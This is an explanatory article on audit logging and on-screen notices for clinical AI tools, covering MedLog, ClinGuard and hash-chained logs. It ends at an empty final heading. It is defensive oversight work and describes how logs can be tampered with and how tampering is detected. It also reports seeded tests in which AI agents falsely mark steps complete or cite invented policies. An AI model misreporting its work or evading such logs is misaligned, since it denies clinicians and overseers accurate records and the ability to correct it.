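# Audit Logs and On-Screen Notices for Clinical AI in Health Systems

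## What are AI event logs and on-screen AI notices?

An AI event log is a hospital's record of each use of an AI model in patient care. It includes the model version, the user, the patient, the input, the output and, if known, what happened afterward. An on-screen notice is any message on a clinician's screen about the use of AI or its limits, such as "AI-generated, check before signing" above a draft letter. Hospitals want both largely because software now estimates risks, drafts notes and answers questions about patients, while a physician or nurse is still responsible for the result. At best, these tools help people spot a model's errors, but they don't make the model more accurate.

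AI event logs and on-screen AI notices both involve the electronic health record, or EHR. The eCQI Resource Center's *Electronic health record (EHR)*, a US government glossary page, defines it as a digital record of a patient's health information that grows over time, across visits and places of care. It can hold progress notes, medications, allergies, laboratory results and X-ray images. Clinicians also use the term for the software that keeps these records. That sense matters more here, because physicians use the software to read the patient's file (the "chart"), order drugs and write notes. Epic Systems, an American company, makes one widely known EHR, and several of the AI tools described below run inside it.

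### The AI inside the record

EHRs included clinical decision support long before they contained language models. The term covers any software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice, scores or alerts, whether or not it uses AI. For example, a fixed rule that compares each new prescription with the patient's allergy list is decision support without AI.

A risk score usually comes from a statistical or machine-learning model that uses vital signs, laboratory values and similar data to calculate how likely a patient is to get worse. If the score crosses a threshold, the system sends an alert. The University Hospital of Bern runs such a model, BEACON, in its intensive care unit to give early warning of circulatory and respiratory failure. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes this deployment as one of the test sites for MedLog, a proposed standard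 for AI event logs.

AI-drafted text comes from large language models (LLMs), which generate prose from the material they receive. Some tools draft replies to patients' messages. Others, known as ambient scribes, turn a recorded conversation into a visit note. The scribe in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, at Stanford Health Care, fills in four sections of the note within minutes of the end of the recording. Other tools draft the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that explains why the patient came in, what the staff did and the patient's condition at discharge.

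Epic sells a tool that drafts the hospital course. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the Dutch academic hospital in Groningen, the tool received demographic data, the patient's listed problems, coded clinical events and certain predefined types of note, in chronological order. Laboratory results and scans reached the model only if somebody had mentioned them in a note. In routine use, the physician gets an editable draft, must review it and decides the final text. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) explains that an earlier version first summarised each longer note, then merged those summaries day by day, then worked from the differences between one day and the next. A detail lost at an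 early step was unlikely to reappear. Newer models can take in more text at once and no longer need these steps.

With a chat tool, the clinician types a question about one patient ("has she ever had a reaction to contrast dye?"), and the software searches the chart and writes an answer. Stanford's ChatEHR works this way, as does Chart Hero, which Penn Medicine describes as a sidebar in the EHR. Duke University's health system has Scout, which attaches a citation to each claim so the user can click through to the source note. Clinicians also ask Scout to draft notes, so chat tools and drafting tools overlap.

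### One summary, three records

The following case is invented, though the software in it resembles the tools above.

A 58-year-old man spends five days in hospital with pneumonia. On the second night he receives ampicillin, a penicillin, and within the hour he has hives and starts to wheeze. The night physician stops the drug, chooses a different antibiotic and writes a short note about the reaction. She means to add penicillin to the allergy list but never does. On the fifth day Dr. Varga, who met the patient that morning, opens his discharge summary and clicks a button, and the drafting tool produces a fluent hospital course. It includes the change of antibiotics on day two but not the reason for it.

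The draft has a coloured strip across the top with the words "AI-generated draft. Review for accuracy before signing." This is a banner, a notice that does not stop the clinician's work. The hospital could have chosen an interruptive alert, a message that Dr. Varga would have to answer or dismiss before continuing. The Association for Pathology Informatics' *Term list* describes interruptive decision support as information that halts the user's workflow, typically by popping up unasked. Dr. Varga looks at the laboratory results, corrects the date of a follow-up visit and signs the draft.

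The access log now has some new rows. An access log is the EHR's own timestamped list of who opened or changed which part of a record. Hospital staff mostly call it the audit log or audit trail, which invites confusion, because people also use AI event logs for audits. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage*, print real rows from an Epic system, and each consists of a staff member, a patient, an action and a time. Dr. Varga's morning would look something like this:

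| Time | User | Patient | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:01:40 | VARGA | 4471 | Patient summary viewed |
| 11:02:15 | VARGA | 4471 | Discharge summary opened |
| 11:04:50 | VARGA | 4471 | Laboratory results viewed |
| 11:05:31 | VARGA | 4471 | Discharge summary edited |
| 11:06:08 | VARGA | 4471 | Discharge summary signed |

An investigator can learn from these rows that Dr. Varga spent about four minutes on the summary and did not open the night physician's note during that time. But the rows contain neither the draft nor the banner, and Noori and colleagues point out that such logs do not capture the use of AI models. Even if an EHR added a row for the click on the drafting button, these four columns would have no place for the model's version or the text it produced.

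Access logs generally record little content. ONC, the US federal office that oversees the certification of health software, wants investigators to be able to reconstruct the sequence of changes to a chart from the log. But under its guidance, an entry can show that a user opened the medication list without naming any drug on it. The log also may not preserve what the user saw. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* describes a system whose access logs did not keep successive versions of lists that change over time, such as medication lists. To see how a physician's message list looked on a given day, someone had to rebuild it from older data.

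An AI event log would have added an entry at 11:02, when the drafting tool ran. The entry would record the tool, the model version, Dr. Varga as the user and the man as the patient. It would also include or link to the notes given to the model, and include the draft before anyone edited it. A link to the signed text could be added later, so that a reader could see that only a date had changed.

The logged inputs help the hospital find out why the summary omitted the reaction. If they include the night note, the model received the information and left it out, so the problem is in the model or its instructions. If the note is missing, perhaps because its type was not on the predefined list, the model never received the information and the hospital should fix the list. The signed summary and the access log look the same in both cases.

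Duke already keeps roughly this kind of record. It logs each request to Scout as an event that links one user, one patient record, one response and one set of citations, according to Yeh, Gao and colleagues' *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026). At Stanford, every call from ChatEHR to a language model passes through a single gateway that logs it, as *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (Stanford HAI, 2025) describes.

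The medical record, by contrast, is the clinical account of the patient that other clinicians read and act on. At 11:06, a discharge summary that listed no allergy entered the record under Dr. Varga's name. The night note is still in the record, a few screens away. A family doctor who receives only the summary has no reason to avoid penicillin and no sign that software wrote most of the page, because in this hospital the banner appears only on the drafting screen and disappears when the physician signs. Stanford's ambient scribe setup instead adds a statement to the note itself that the clinician reviewed it and that the patient knew about the tool. A hospital could also attach an AI label (a machine-readable tag showing that AI produced or changed a piece of data) or a fuller provenance record, which gives the model, the input and the human reviewer. Unlike an event log entry, these can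 be sent with the text to the family doctor's office.

Clinicians on the ward almost never see the logs, though they use the medical record all day. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* classes the access log as metadata that casual users of the system do not see. They would not normally see an AI event log either. Dr. Varga could not have used either log to catch her mistake at the time. She had only the draft, the banner and whatever she chose to open in the chart.

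### Why a careful physician signs it

AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician's job changing from making decisions to reviewing what AI has produced. The clinician becomes the last check before AI output reaches the patient. This arrangement depends on people reviewing well, and AHRQ doubts that they always do.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. AHRQ adds that it grows under time pressure and heavy workload. Hospitals often buy these tools to relieve those same pressures. The agency distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones, as when a physician who has read two hundred good drafts reads the next one less closely.

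Over-reliance is narrower than automation bias, which is a disposition in a person. It means accepting wrong AI output on a particular occasion, and its opposite, under-reliance, means rejecting correct output. An observer can count cases of over-reliance only by knowing what the correct output would have been. Dr. Varga's signature was over-reliance, but it is harder to tell whether automation bias caused it. She may have trusted the draft too much, or a nurse may have called her away at 11:05.

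An override occurs when a clinician rejects an AI recommendation or acts against it. For example, a risk score might flag a patient for sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), but the physician starts no treatment because she knows that the fast heart rate is normal for this patient. She may be right, so hospitals can learn little about safety from a count of overrides until someone judges the individual cases. Hospitals also use the word for dismissing ordinary rule-based alerts. AI-drafted text often contains no definite recommendation to override, and the physician simply deletes or adds sentences before signing.

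The missing allergy was hard to catch, harder than an invented one would have been. A reader can check each statement in a draft against the chart, but Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmitEHR* that an omission leaves no fixed set of claims to verify. The reader has to go through the chart, decide what matters and then see whether the summary covers it, which is most of the work the tool was meant to save. Citations do not help much either, because a fact missing from the draft has no citation to click.

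An interruptive alert might have slowed Dr. Varga down, or she might have closed it without reading it, as she does many others. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to alerts when there are many of them and few matter. AHRQ PSNet, the agency's patient-safety site, warns that clinicians stop responding to the trivial alerts and then miss the critical ones too. An AI notice is especially exposed to alert fatigue if it is designed to appear in identical words on every draft, good or bad. The banner above the pneumonia summary was accurate, but the same banner had appeared on every other draft that week.

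### Three purposes, and what would count as success

Supporters of logs and notices claim that these tools track how clinicians use AI, support oversight of it, and reduce over-reliance on it. People tend to treat these benefits as the same thing, but a hospital can achieve one without the others.

Tracking is the simplest purpose. Noori and colleagues write that medicine has no standard way to record how, when, by whom and for whom AI models are run, and an event log directly fills that gap. A hospital needs evidence that the log is complete. It could sample occasions when it knows a model ran, perhaps from the vendor's bills, and check that each one has an entry with the right patient, user and model version. Notices contribute little to tracking. They show the person at the screen that AI was involved, but the hospital learns nothing from them unless a log also records that they appeared.

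Oversight also requires somebody to read the log and act on it. If the family doctor phones to ask why the antibiotics changed, the hospital can use an AI event log to find every summary that the same model version drafted and check for other missing reactions. One reason Yeh and colleagues give for Scout's records is that they help identify users whom a defect may have affected and allow staff to reassess a task after a change of model. A large log alone does not prove that oversight is taking place. Good evidence would be a fault that staff found through the log, a repair that followed, and some reason to think that complaints from the wards would not have revealed the fault just as quickly.

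The claim about over-reliance concerns behaviour and is the hardest to establish. A notice is meant to make clinicians check text more closely by telling them that AI wrote it. A log could help only later and indirectly, if managers used it to find tasks where wrong output goes uncaught and then changed the training or the software. Clinicians' own reports that a banner makes them more careful would not prove that over-reliance had fallen. Neither would a rise in edits or overrides, since some of those may remove correct content.

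A comparison would settle it. Trials of on-screen warnings give one group of clinicians the warning and another group the same output without it, then count the mistakes each group accepts. When the researchers plant the mistakes themselves, this is called a seeded-error test. The pneumonia summary would be a decent test item. Half the physicians would see the banner, half would not, and the researchers would count how many in each group looked for the reason behind the change of antibiotic. The test would also need sound drafts, to show whether the banner had made physicians better at spotting errors or only more suspicious of everything.

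## What should a log of clinical AI use record?

The access log shows that Dr. Varga opened and signed the discharge summary, but not which model drafted it, which notes the model received, or what the draft contained before she edited it.

Many developers publish a model card, which describes a model's design, intended use, test results and known limits, and some publish a data sheet about the training data. Both describe the model before clinical use, whereas Noori and colleagues designed MedLog to record what happens each time a model is used. They took the idea from syslog, the standard format in which computers and network devices send event messages to a central server.

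### Nine fields for each model run

MedLog creates one record each time a model runs. The record has nine fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback.

The header includes an event identifier, the server, the protocol version, the time the software fetched the patient's data and the time it called the model. A hospital needs both times because if the software fetches the data at nine and calls the model at noon, the output can't reflect a blood test done at ten.

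The model field names the model and its exact version, with links to the model card and data sheet. If there is no data sheet, the field gives the version of the training data and any databases that the model searched. It also records changes made to the model at the time of use. Without this field, a hospital could not tell whether a draft came from before or after an update, since the on-screen button may look the same.

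MedLog's user field must record at least the software process that called the model, and should also record the person behind that process where possible. An entry might therefore list a drafting service, the EHR that called it, and Dr. Varga, who was logged in to the EHR. A nightly job that scores every patient has no person behind it. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that a run is easier to attribute to one clinician in an outpatient clinic than on a ward where a team shares the patients. The target field identifies the patient or, for administrative tools, something like an insurance claim. It is optional because some models produce nothing about a particular person or case.

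Inputs are whatever the model received, such as blood pressure and other numbers for a risk score, or the instructions and chart text for a language model. If an input is too large to copy, as with a scan, the record contains its identifier instead.

MedLog separates artifacts from outputs. Artifacts are by-products for engineers, including retrieved passages, intermediate reasoning text and confidence estimates. Outputs are what the software is designed to show people. The distinction could be important in a dispute. If the drafting tool had calculated low confidence in its account of day two but never displayed it, the log would record that figure as an artifact, and it would be unfair to blame Dr. Varga for ignoring it.

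The outcomes field records what clinicians did next and what happened to the patient. It is the hardest field to fill in honestly, because a blood test that follows an alarm may be a response to the alarm, or the physician may have noticed the same deterioration independently. Noori and colleagues suggest several ways to make the link, including a clinician's own statement and closeness in time, and they want the record to state how strong the link is. This field can also include rows from the access log, so an AI event log can build on that older log. The last field, feedback, holds users' ratings and comments.

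None of the nine fields is reserved for the on-screen notice. A hospital that wanted to study its notices would have to add them to the log, most sensibly with the outputs, since the notice and the draft appear together.

### Building the record from messages

MedLog assembles each record from several messages because the nine fields can't all be filled in at once. The draft doesn't exist when the model starts, and the signature comes minutes or hours later. The first message, sent as the model starts, creates the event identifier and contains the header, model, user, target and inputs. Later messages repeat the identifier and add artifacts, outputs, outcomes or feedback as these become available.

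This order preserves evidence of failures. If the model crashed after Dr. Varga clicked the button, a system that logged only finished drafts would have no record of her request. MedLog would have the first message and an empty outputs field. Staff who collected such cases might find, for example, that the tool fails on patients with very long stays.

An empty outputs field can mean that the model failed, or that the draft reached the screen but the message about it was lost. Noori and colleagues want logging to run in the background so that it never delays a model, an alert or a clinical action. That seems right for an intensive care alarm, but it allows a clinician to act on output that the log never received. An explicit error message from the drafting tool would remove some of the doubt about why a field is empty.

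Many tools call a model repeatedly for one task. In the pilot at the University of California San Diego, for example, a language model answers questions for a mandatory report on sepsis care. It answers each question seven times so that the software can take a majority vote, and the median patient had 63 MedLog records. MedLog can give all the calls for one task the same run identifier, and a parent event identifier can link each call to the earlier event it belongs under.

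The older drafting tool that Small and colleagues described, which summarised single notes and then merged the summaries day by day, shows why the links are useful. If the note about the penicillin reaction had gone through it, one event would contain the summary of that note, another the merged account of day two, and a third the final text. An investigator could open them in order and find the step that left out the hives and wheezing. The inputs field has to list every summary used in a merge, because a single parent identifier can't name them all.

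Agents, AI systems that choose their own next step, are harder to log. An agent might search the chart, consult a second model and update its memory before it answers, so it isn't obvious where one model run ends and another begins. Noori and colleagues propose the linked identifiers as a solution but leave demonstrating them on agentic systems to future work.

### The record of Dr. Varga's draft

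Here is a full record for the pneumonia summary, assuming a newer tool that writes the draft in a single call. The identifiers are invented, and the times fit the access log. Nine days after discharge, the family doctor phones to ask why the antibiotics changed, and Dr. Varga then adds the feedback.

| Field | Added at | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 11:02:21 | Event E-20417; run R-8830; no parent event; server DRAFT-02; chart data fetched 11:02:19; model called 11:02:21; MedLog version 0.0.1 |
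| Model | 11:02:21 | Hospital-course drafter, version 3.2; links to model card and data sheet; no changes at time of use |
| User | 11:02:21 | Drafting service, called from the EHR session of VARGA |
| Target | 11:02:21 | Patient 4471, current admission |
| Inputs | 11:02:21 | Instruction template 12; age, sex and problem list; coded events, including "ampicillin stopped" and "levofloxacin started" on day 2; pointers to fixed versions of 11 notes (1 admission, 8 daily progress, 2 consultation) |
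| Artifacts | Not added | None kept; the hospital keeps them for 1 draft in 50 |
| Outputs | 11:02:34 | Pointer to the unedited draft (312 words); banner text 4 shown above it |
| Outcomes | 11:06:08 | Follow-up date changed at 11:05:31; summary signed at 11:06:08; pointer to signed text; strength of link: certain, same document; access-log rows attached |
| Feedback | 9 days later | VARGA: "No reason given for antibiotic change. Patient had reacted to ampicillin." |

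The inputs show why the tool made the mistake, which was not clear from the signed summary. The tool received three types of note, and the night physician's short note was of a fourth type, so a better model would have made the same mistake. The draft still mentioned the change of antibiotics because that change was in the coded events.

The record is less informative about Dr. Varga. Whether she read the paragraph on day two is anyone's guess.

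### Cutting the volume, and what each saving costs

Logging one discharge summary takes only a few pointers and a page of text, but tools that run continuously generate much more data. BEACON, the warning system in Bern's intensive care unit, recalculates each patient's risk every five minutes. In 114 days it produced 223,840 records from 212 admissions, or over a thousand per admission. BEACON's model for circulatory failure uses almost 600 calculated values each time. Noori and colleagues expect MedLog to need gigabytes to terabytes of storage per hospital per day.

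They limit the amount of data mainly by keeping a compact record of every run and a detailed trace of only some. The hospital in the example keeps a trace for one draft in 50, chosen at random. A random sample gives a fair picture of ordinary drafts, but it easily misses rare faults. If a fault spoils 20 drafts a year, the chance that at least one of them has a trace is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. And when somebody complains about a particular draft, there is a 98% chance that it has no trace. This is probably acceptable if hospitals sample only the traces. If they sampled whole records, they could no longer list every patient for whom a faulty version had written a summary.

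A hospital can instead save the detail only when something looks risky, or for a while after a major update. Noori and colleagues warn that this skews the log toward cases that people already recognise as unusual. Slow failures and long-term automation bias may occur in the routine cases. Dr. Varga's draft would probably not have triggered a detailed record, since it was fluent and she signed it after one small edit.

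The MedLog pilot in Ho Chi Minh City had a more severe version of the same problem. A model there estimates the severity of tetanus from a finger sensor, and the software created a record only when the estimated probability passed 50%. Those records alone are not enough to count the deteriorations the model missed, because they exclude the times when it raised no alert.

Tiered retention means deleting the details early and keeping summaries for longer. Where no law sets the retention period, the hospital has to guess how long afterwards questions will come up. The family doctor phoned after nine days, but the patient might not receive penicillin again for three years. If only a monthly table of drafts and edits remained by then, nobody could use it to find out which notes the model had received.

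Pointers save the most space for large inputs, and they keep copies of patient data out of the log. Bern's records point to cells in the hospital's research database. But a pointer works only as long as the data stays where it points. The Bern hospital moved to a new data management system in 2024 and had to revise how BEACON's inputs mapped onto it. Another such move could break old pointers. A pointer to a draft also fails if the EHR discards the unedited text when the physician signs, which leaves the log with no record of the output.

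A pointer can also lead to the wrong data. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for supervising AI agents that coordinate care. In a sample record from the paper, one pointer is a search for the patient's most recent creatinine result (a test of kidney function), and the same search a week later could return a different number. The record also includes a hash, a short code calculated from the original data, which would show that the data had changed but couldn't recover the old value. Pointers should therefore lead to fixed versions of the data, as the pointers to the 11 notes do.

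Thousands of drafts may use the same instruction template, so a hospital can save space and lose very little by storing the template once and referring to it by number. Noori and colleagues allow a much larger cut for clinics with few resources, which can begin by recording only the header, model and outputs. Such a clinic could count its model runs and read the outputs, but it might not be able to identify the patient.

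A hospital should decide in advance what its log will leave out. Noori and colleagues point out that an organisation could reduce its recorded adverse events by logging less. They also note that the log will never include a physician's use of a consumer chatbot on a personal phone.

### How a hash chain exposes tampering

Suppose that after the family doctor's call, an administrator adds the night note to the list in Dr. Varga's record and changes the number of notes from 11 to 12. The vendor's model now appears to have ignored a note that the hospital never sent. MedLog's nine fields would not reveal the change.

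A hash chain would make changes to the log much harder to hide. In a hash chain, each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. The same data always produce the same hash, and even a small change produces a different one. ClinGuard's ledger uses a hash chain.

Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy one. It reduces each entry to one number, adds the previous hash, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses 000 as the previous hash.

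| Entry | Number in the entry | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model called | 11 notes | 000 | (0 + 11) × 37 = 407 | 407 |
| 2. Draft returned | 312 words | 407 | (407 + 312) × 37 = 26,603 | 603 |
| 3. Summary signed | 1 edit | 603 | (603 + 1) × 37 = 22,348 | 348 |

If the administrator changes 11 to 12, the hash of entry 1 becomes 444. Entry 2 still contains 407, so anyone who recalculates the chain will see the mismatch. The administrator could replace 407 with 444, but then the hash of entry 2 becomes 972, which doesn't match the 603 in entry 3. If the administrator corrects entry 3 too, the final hash becomes 001 and all three entries are consistent again.

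At that point, only someone who knows that the final hash used to be 348 can detect the fraud. Wu and colleagues therefore require the hospital to regularly send the latest hash to a witness outside the team that runs the system. They also require storage that can't be overwritten and a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff. The software signs each entry with a secret key, so an intruder without the key can't forge a convincing replacement.

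The witness is also needed to detect deletions at the end of the chain, because if the administrator removed entry 3, the first two would still match. The witness can verify only entries made before the last hash it received. If the hospital sends a hash every midnight, a summary signed at 11:06 has no outside protection for almost 13 hours.

A hash chain doesn't verify that entries are accurate or complete. If the drafting tool reports the wrong model version, the chain preserves the mistake, and if the tool never sends a message, the chain shows no gap. Protecting the entries that do arrive takes little computing time. In tests on a single workstation, Wu and colleagues added an entry in about 0.04 milliseconds and checked a chain of 100,000 entries in 656 milliseconds.

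A hospital that combined this method with MedLog would do best to chain the separate messages rather than the assembled record. Dr. Varga's late feedback would then be a new entry and wouldn't change any old hash. The hospital could also delete details early if the chain contained only hashes and pointers, as ClinGuard's mostly does. If it deleted the draft, the chain would still verify, and the hospital could use the remaining hash to check whether a copy from someone else's files was genuine.

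### ClinGuard and the source-verified framework

MedLog only records AI use, while ClinGuard's log is part of a system that decides whether an AI agent may act. In the main example, an agent prepares the paperwork to move a patient from hospital to a skilled nursing facility. A separate component with fixed rules checks the agent's proposal, then approves it, sends it back for revision, or blocks it and refers it to a person.

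The resulting decision record includes the data the agent had, the evidence, each policy with its version, the options the agent rejected and the approvals still outstanding. In the sample record, the agent proposes to send the packet without a required screening form. The record identifies the rule that failed and the document to obtain. A MedLog record of the same event would show what the agent proposed but would have no dedicated field for why the software stopped it.

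The two designs also respond differently when logging breaks down. MedLog lets clinical work continue, which suits an alarm about failing circulation because the alarm can't wait. ClinGuard authorises no change if it can't write to its ledger, and Wu and colleagues accept that an outage of their system would therefore delay work. That suits referrals, which can usually wait ten minutes. For discharge summaries, a hospital could reasonably choose either approach.

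ClinGuard is a proof of concept that has not run in live care, though a trial at Duke is planned. Wu and colleagues tested it with artificial patients and with MIMIC-IV-FHIR, a research collection of past hospital records. They planted five kinds of fault in the agent's proposals, such as an invented policy number or a step marked complete when it was only partly done. The software caught 91.1% of 1,000 altered proposals for the artificial patients and 87.4% of 500 for the real records. Because they derived the faults from the system's own rules, the results are weak evidence of how well it catches mistakes that arise naturally. No proposal reached approval, partly because the data lacked required forms, so the tests did not cover the steps from approval to a completed action.

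In *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, Alu and Oluwadare (2026) describe a concept for a system but present no prototype or data. The system would answer a clinician's question from a curated medical library, cite a source for each claim, and log the question, the retrieved documents and the steps to the answer. Usefully, it would also log every update to the library, so if a guideline changed in March, an auditor could establish which version the system had used in February.

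A language model can cite a real guideline for something the guideline doesn't contain, so Alu and Oluwadare are too confident when they write that this design would support every assertion with a known source. They themselves list citation accuracy as an unsolved problem.

To protect the log against tampering, they prefer a permissioned ledger, a shared record that only approved parties can write to, because public blockchains may be too slow for clinical use. Wu and colleagues see no need for any distributed ledger within one hospital, where it would add cost without making the log more trustworthy. Their argument seems stronger. A shared ledger becomes useful when organisations without a common administrator, such as a hospital and an insurer, have to trust the same log.

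### Fitting the record into FHIR

Health systems already have a standard format for log entries. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a widely used standard for exchanging health data, and it divides the data into "resources" such as Patient or Observation. AuditEvent is the resource for recording that something happened in a system. Noori and colleagues name it as one place to anchor a MedLog record, but they don't give a mapping for each field. With the element names in FHIR's fifth release, a workable version might look like this:

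| MedLog field | Place in AuditEvent | Dr. Varga's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Header | `recorded`, `occurred` and `source`, with the MedLog identifier as an `entity` | 11:02:21, DRAFT-02, E-20417 |
| Model | `agent`, as a device | Drafter 3.2 |
| User | `agent`, marked as the requestor | VARGA |
| Target | `patient` | 4471 |
| Inputs | One `entity` for each document | 11 notes |
| Artifacts | `entity`, as a link to the stored trace | None |
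| Outputs | `entity`, as a link | Unedited draft |
| Outcomes | No direct equivalent; a later AuditEvent | Signed at 11:06:08 |
| Feedback | No direct equivalent; a separate resource | Comment after 9 days |

AuditEvent's `outcome` element is easy to confuse with MedLog's outcomes field. AuditEvent's element records whether the logged action succeeded or failed. For Dr. Varga's draft, the value would be "success" because the tool returned a text. MedLog's field records what happened to the text and to the patient.

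AuditEvent is better suited to indexing MedLog records than to storing them in full. It can link to the notes and the draft, and a hospital could keep the full MedLog record elsewhere under the same identifier. Staff could then search for AI runs alongside ordinary views of the chart. Under FHIR, an AuditEvent is meant to stay unchanged once a system has written it, so each later MedLog message would need its own AuditEvent.

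### How far MedLog has spread

Noori and colleagues published MedLog as a preprint in October 2025, and the abstract mentioned no deployments. The revised paper adds four pilots, in Bern, Ho Chi Minh City, San Diego and New York, run by teams that included some of the paper's authors. The New York pilot logged an Epic model that predicts missed appointments, and one of the authors works for Epic, but this does not establish that Epic has adopted the protocol.

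The pilots also didn't test cases like Dr. Varga's, since none of them logged a tool that drafts notes or answers clinicians' questions about a chart. The language model in San Diego worked on quality reports, and the tetanus alerts went to a study doctor who wasn't treating the patients.

The format is still unsettled. Each site adapted MedLog to its own systems, and Noori and colleagues write that common standards for exchanging the records have yet to emerge. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification*, the technical description for programmers, is at version 0.0.1 and lists a field called "metadata" where the paper has "header". This mismatch would be easy to fix, but hospitals can't pool their records until their software uses the same field names.

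If a hospital's AI requests pass through a gateway it controls, it can start logging them there without outside help. For tools that run entirely on a vendor's servers, it would need the vendor's help. Vendors have a reason to hesitate, since a large collection of a model's inputs and outputs could help a competitor imitate the model.

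## What have hospitals learned from these logs, and who acts on them?

The four MedLog pilots lasted between three and ten months, and each logged a different kind of model.

| Site | What the model does | Length | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care | 114 days | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Warns of worsening tetanus, using a finger sensor | 289 days | 15 | 3,406 |
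| San Diego | Answers questions for a mandatory sepsis report | 89 days | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicts missed appointments | 244 days | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

Noori and colleagues found something of interest at every site, but they report only one resulting change in how a hospital used its model. The intensive care unit in Bern stopped sending doctors one group of alarms.

### Faults that turned up in the records

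Doctors in Bern had said that BEACON, the unit's early-warning model, went off a lot just after patients arrived. The log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission. These early alarms didn't pick out the patients in most danger, since the alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later went into organ failure (16.4%) as for those who stayed stable (17.4%). The hospital therefore introduced a suppression rule. BEACON can still generate an alert during the first hour, but the software doesn't send it to the physician.

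The rule seems reasonable, since a new patient in intensive care already has a doctor at the bedside. But it will also hide some correct alarms, and Noori and colleagues report no results from after the change.

The second fault was more dangerous, and nobody at the bedside could have seen it. BEACON relies partly on lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when tissues are short of oxygen. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they are worried about a patient, so the model had apparently learned to treat a recent test as a sign of illness. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average risk BEACON predicted was 0.18 when the last laboratory result was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

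A doctor who saw the score fall could easily conclude that the patient was improving, when the data had gone stale. Some of the drop may be real, because a patient who goes a day without a lactate test was probably more stable at that point, but that is unlikely to explain an eighteenfold difference among patients who were all about to get worse. BEACON's developers checked for this problem before deployment and found only a minor effect, but their test excluded the times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when the problem occurs.

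Bern's records also showed that the model worked less well for some groups of patients. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. For circulatory failure, BEACON's AUROC was 0.87 in male patients and 0.81 in female patients. For respiratory failure, it was 0.97 in patients under 50 and 0.82 in those aged 65 or over. Older patients make up much of an intensive care unit's population.

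The New York model started out much weaker, with an AUROC of 0.646. Epic developed it from appointments made between 2014 and 2017. Schedulers at the Mount Sinai Health System can use its scores to decide whom to call or which slots to double-book. During heat waves, floods and storms, the share of missed appointments rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points from its usual 18.8%, and the model's AUROC fell by as much as 0.084.

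Most schedulers could have guessed that people miss appointments in a flood, but the problem with the evening clinics was less obvious. The model predicted that 31.7% of evening patients would fail to attend, and 58.5% did. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records, so a figure for the whole health system would have hidden the error. Women's health visits made up 42.2% of evening appointments, compared with 5.9% during the rest of the day, which may be why a model tuned to daytime clinics got the evening ones wrong.

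At other times of day, the model instead overestimated missed appointments by 5 to 13 points. If a clinic double-books because of such a score, both patients may turn up.

The researchers had to combine the log with storm records from the US National Weather Service to find the weather effect. Hospitals can use a log to answer a question like this only if someone thinks to ask it and knows where to get the missing data.

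### What clinicians did after an alarm

In Bern, doctors ordered more lactate tests after BEACON raised an alarm. Noori and colleagues compared the four hours after an alarm with random periods from the same patient's stay, using only alarms that followed at least eight quiet hours. Testing rose from 60% in the comparison periods to 74% after alarms. After adjustment for the time since the last test, the rate of testing was 84% higher after an alarm (hazard ratio 1.84, 95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62).

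This doesn't prove that the alarms caused the tests, since the doctors may have noticed the same deterioration themselves. A better comparison would use alarms that the software calculated but didn't show to anyone. Bern is well placed to try this, because the pilot took place inside a randomised trial in which parts of the unit alternate between periods with and without BEACON alerts. But the MedLog records cover only patients in the group with alerts, so the hospital would also need to log predictions for the other patients without displaying them.

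If the alarms do prompt tests, they worsen the stale-data problem for patients who don't set one off. These patients are less likely to get a new test, and as their old results age, their predicted risk falls, making an alarm even less likely.

The Ho Chi Minh City pilot recorded responses more directly. The software counted an alert as "handled" if the recipient interacted with it and "ignored" if not. Alerts about patients with the most severe grade of tetanus were more likely to be ignored than alerts about milder cases. Noori and colleagues suggest that recipients may have been tired of alerts, unsure what they meant, or already aware that the patient was very ill.

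The recipient was a study clinician with no treatment decision to make, so this is not evidence about doctors who are treating patients. The comparison also covers only the hours from 6 a.m. to 4 p.m., when study clinicians were available, which leaves out most of the hours when high-probability alerts were most common. At night, 39.8% of the model's alerts had a probability of at least 90%, compared with 14.6% by day.

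One advantage of the arrangement was that the staff treating the patients didn't know about the alerts, so the model could not have influenced when they recognised that the disease had worsened. For one patient, the researchers compared each alert with the time the disease reached the most severe grade. The study clinician had confirmed eight alerts as correct and had dismissed or doubted another five in the six hours before the change. Those five now look like early warnings.

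But the same patient also set off 24 false alerts, so it was sensible to doubt the model. It was particularly poor at recognising recovery. Most of its training patients came from studies that stopped collecting sensor data around the fifth day in hospital, whereas recovery from tetanus can take weeks or months. Doctors would therefore often have been right to ignore an alert late in a patient's stay.

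### Checking what a language model wrote

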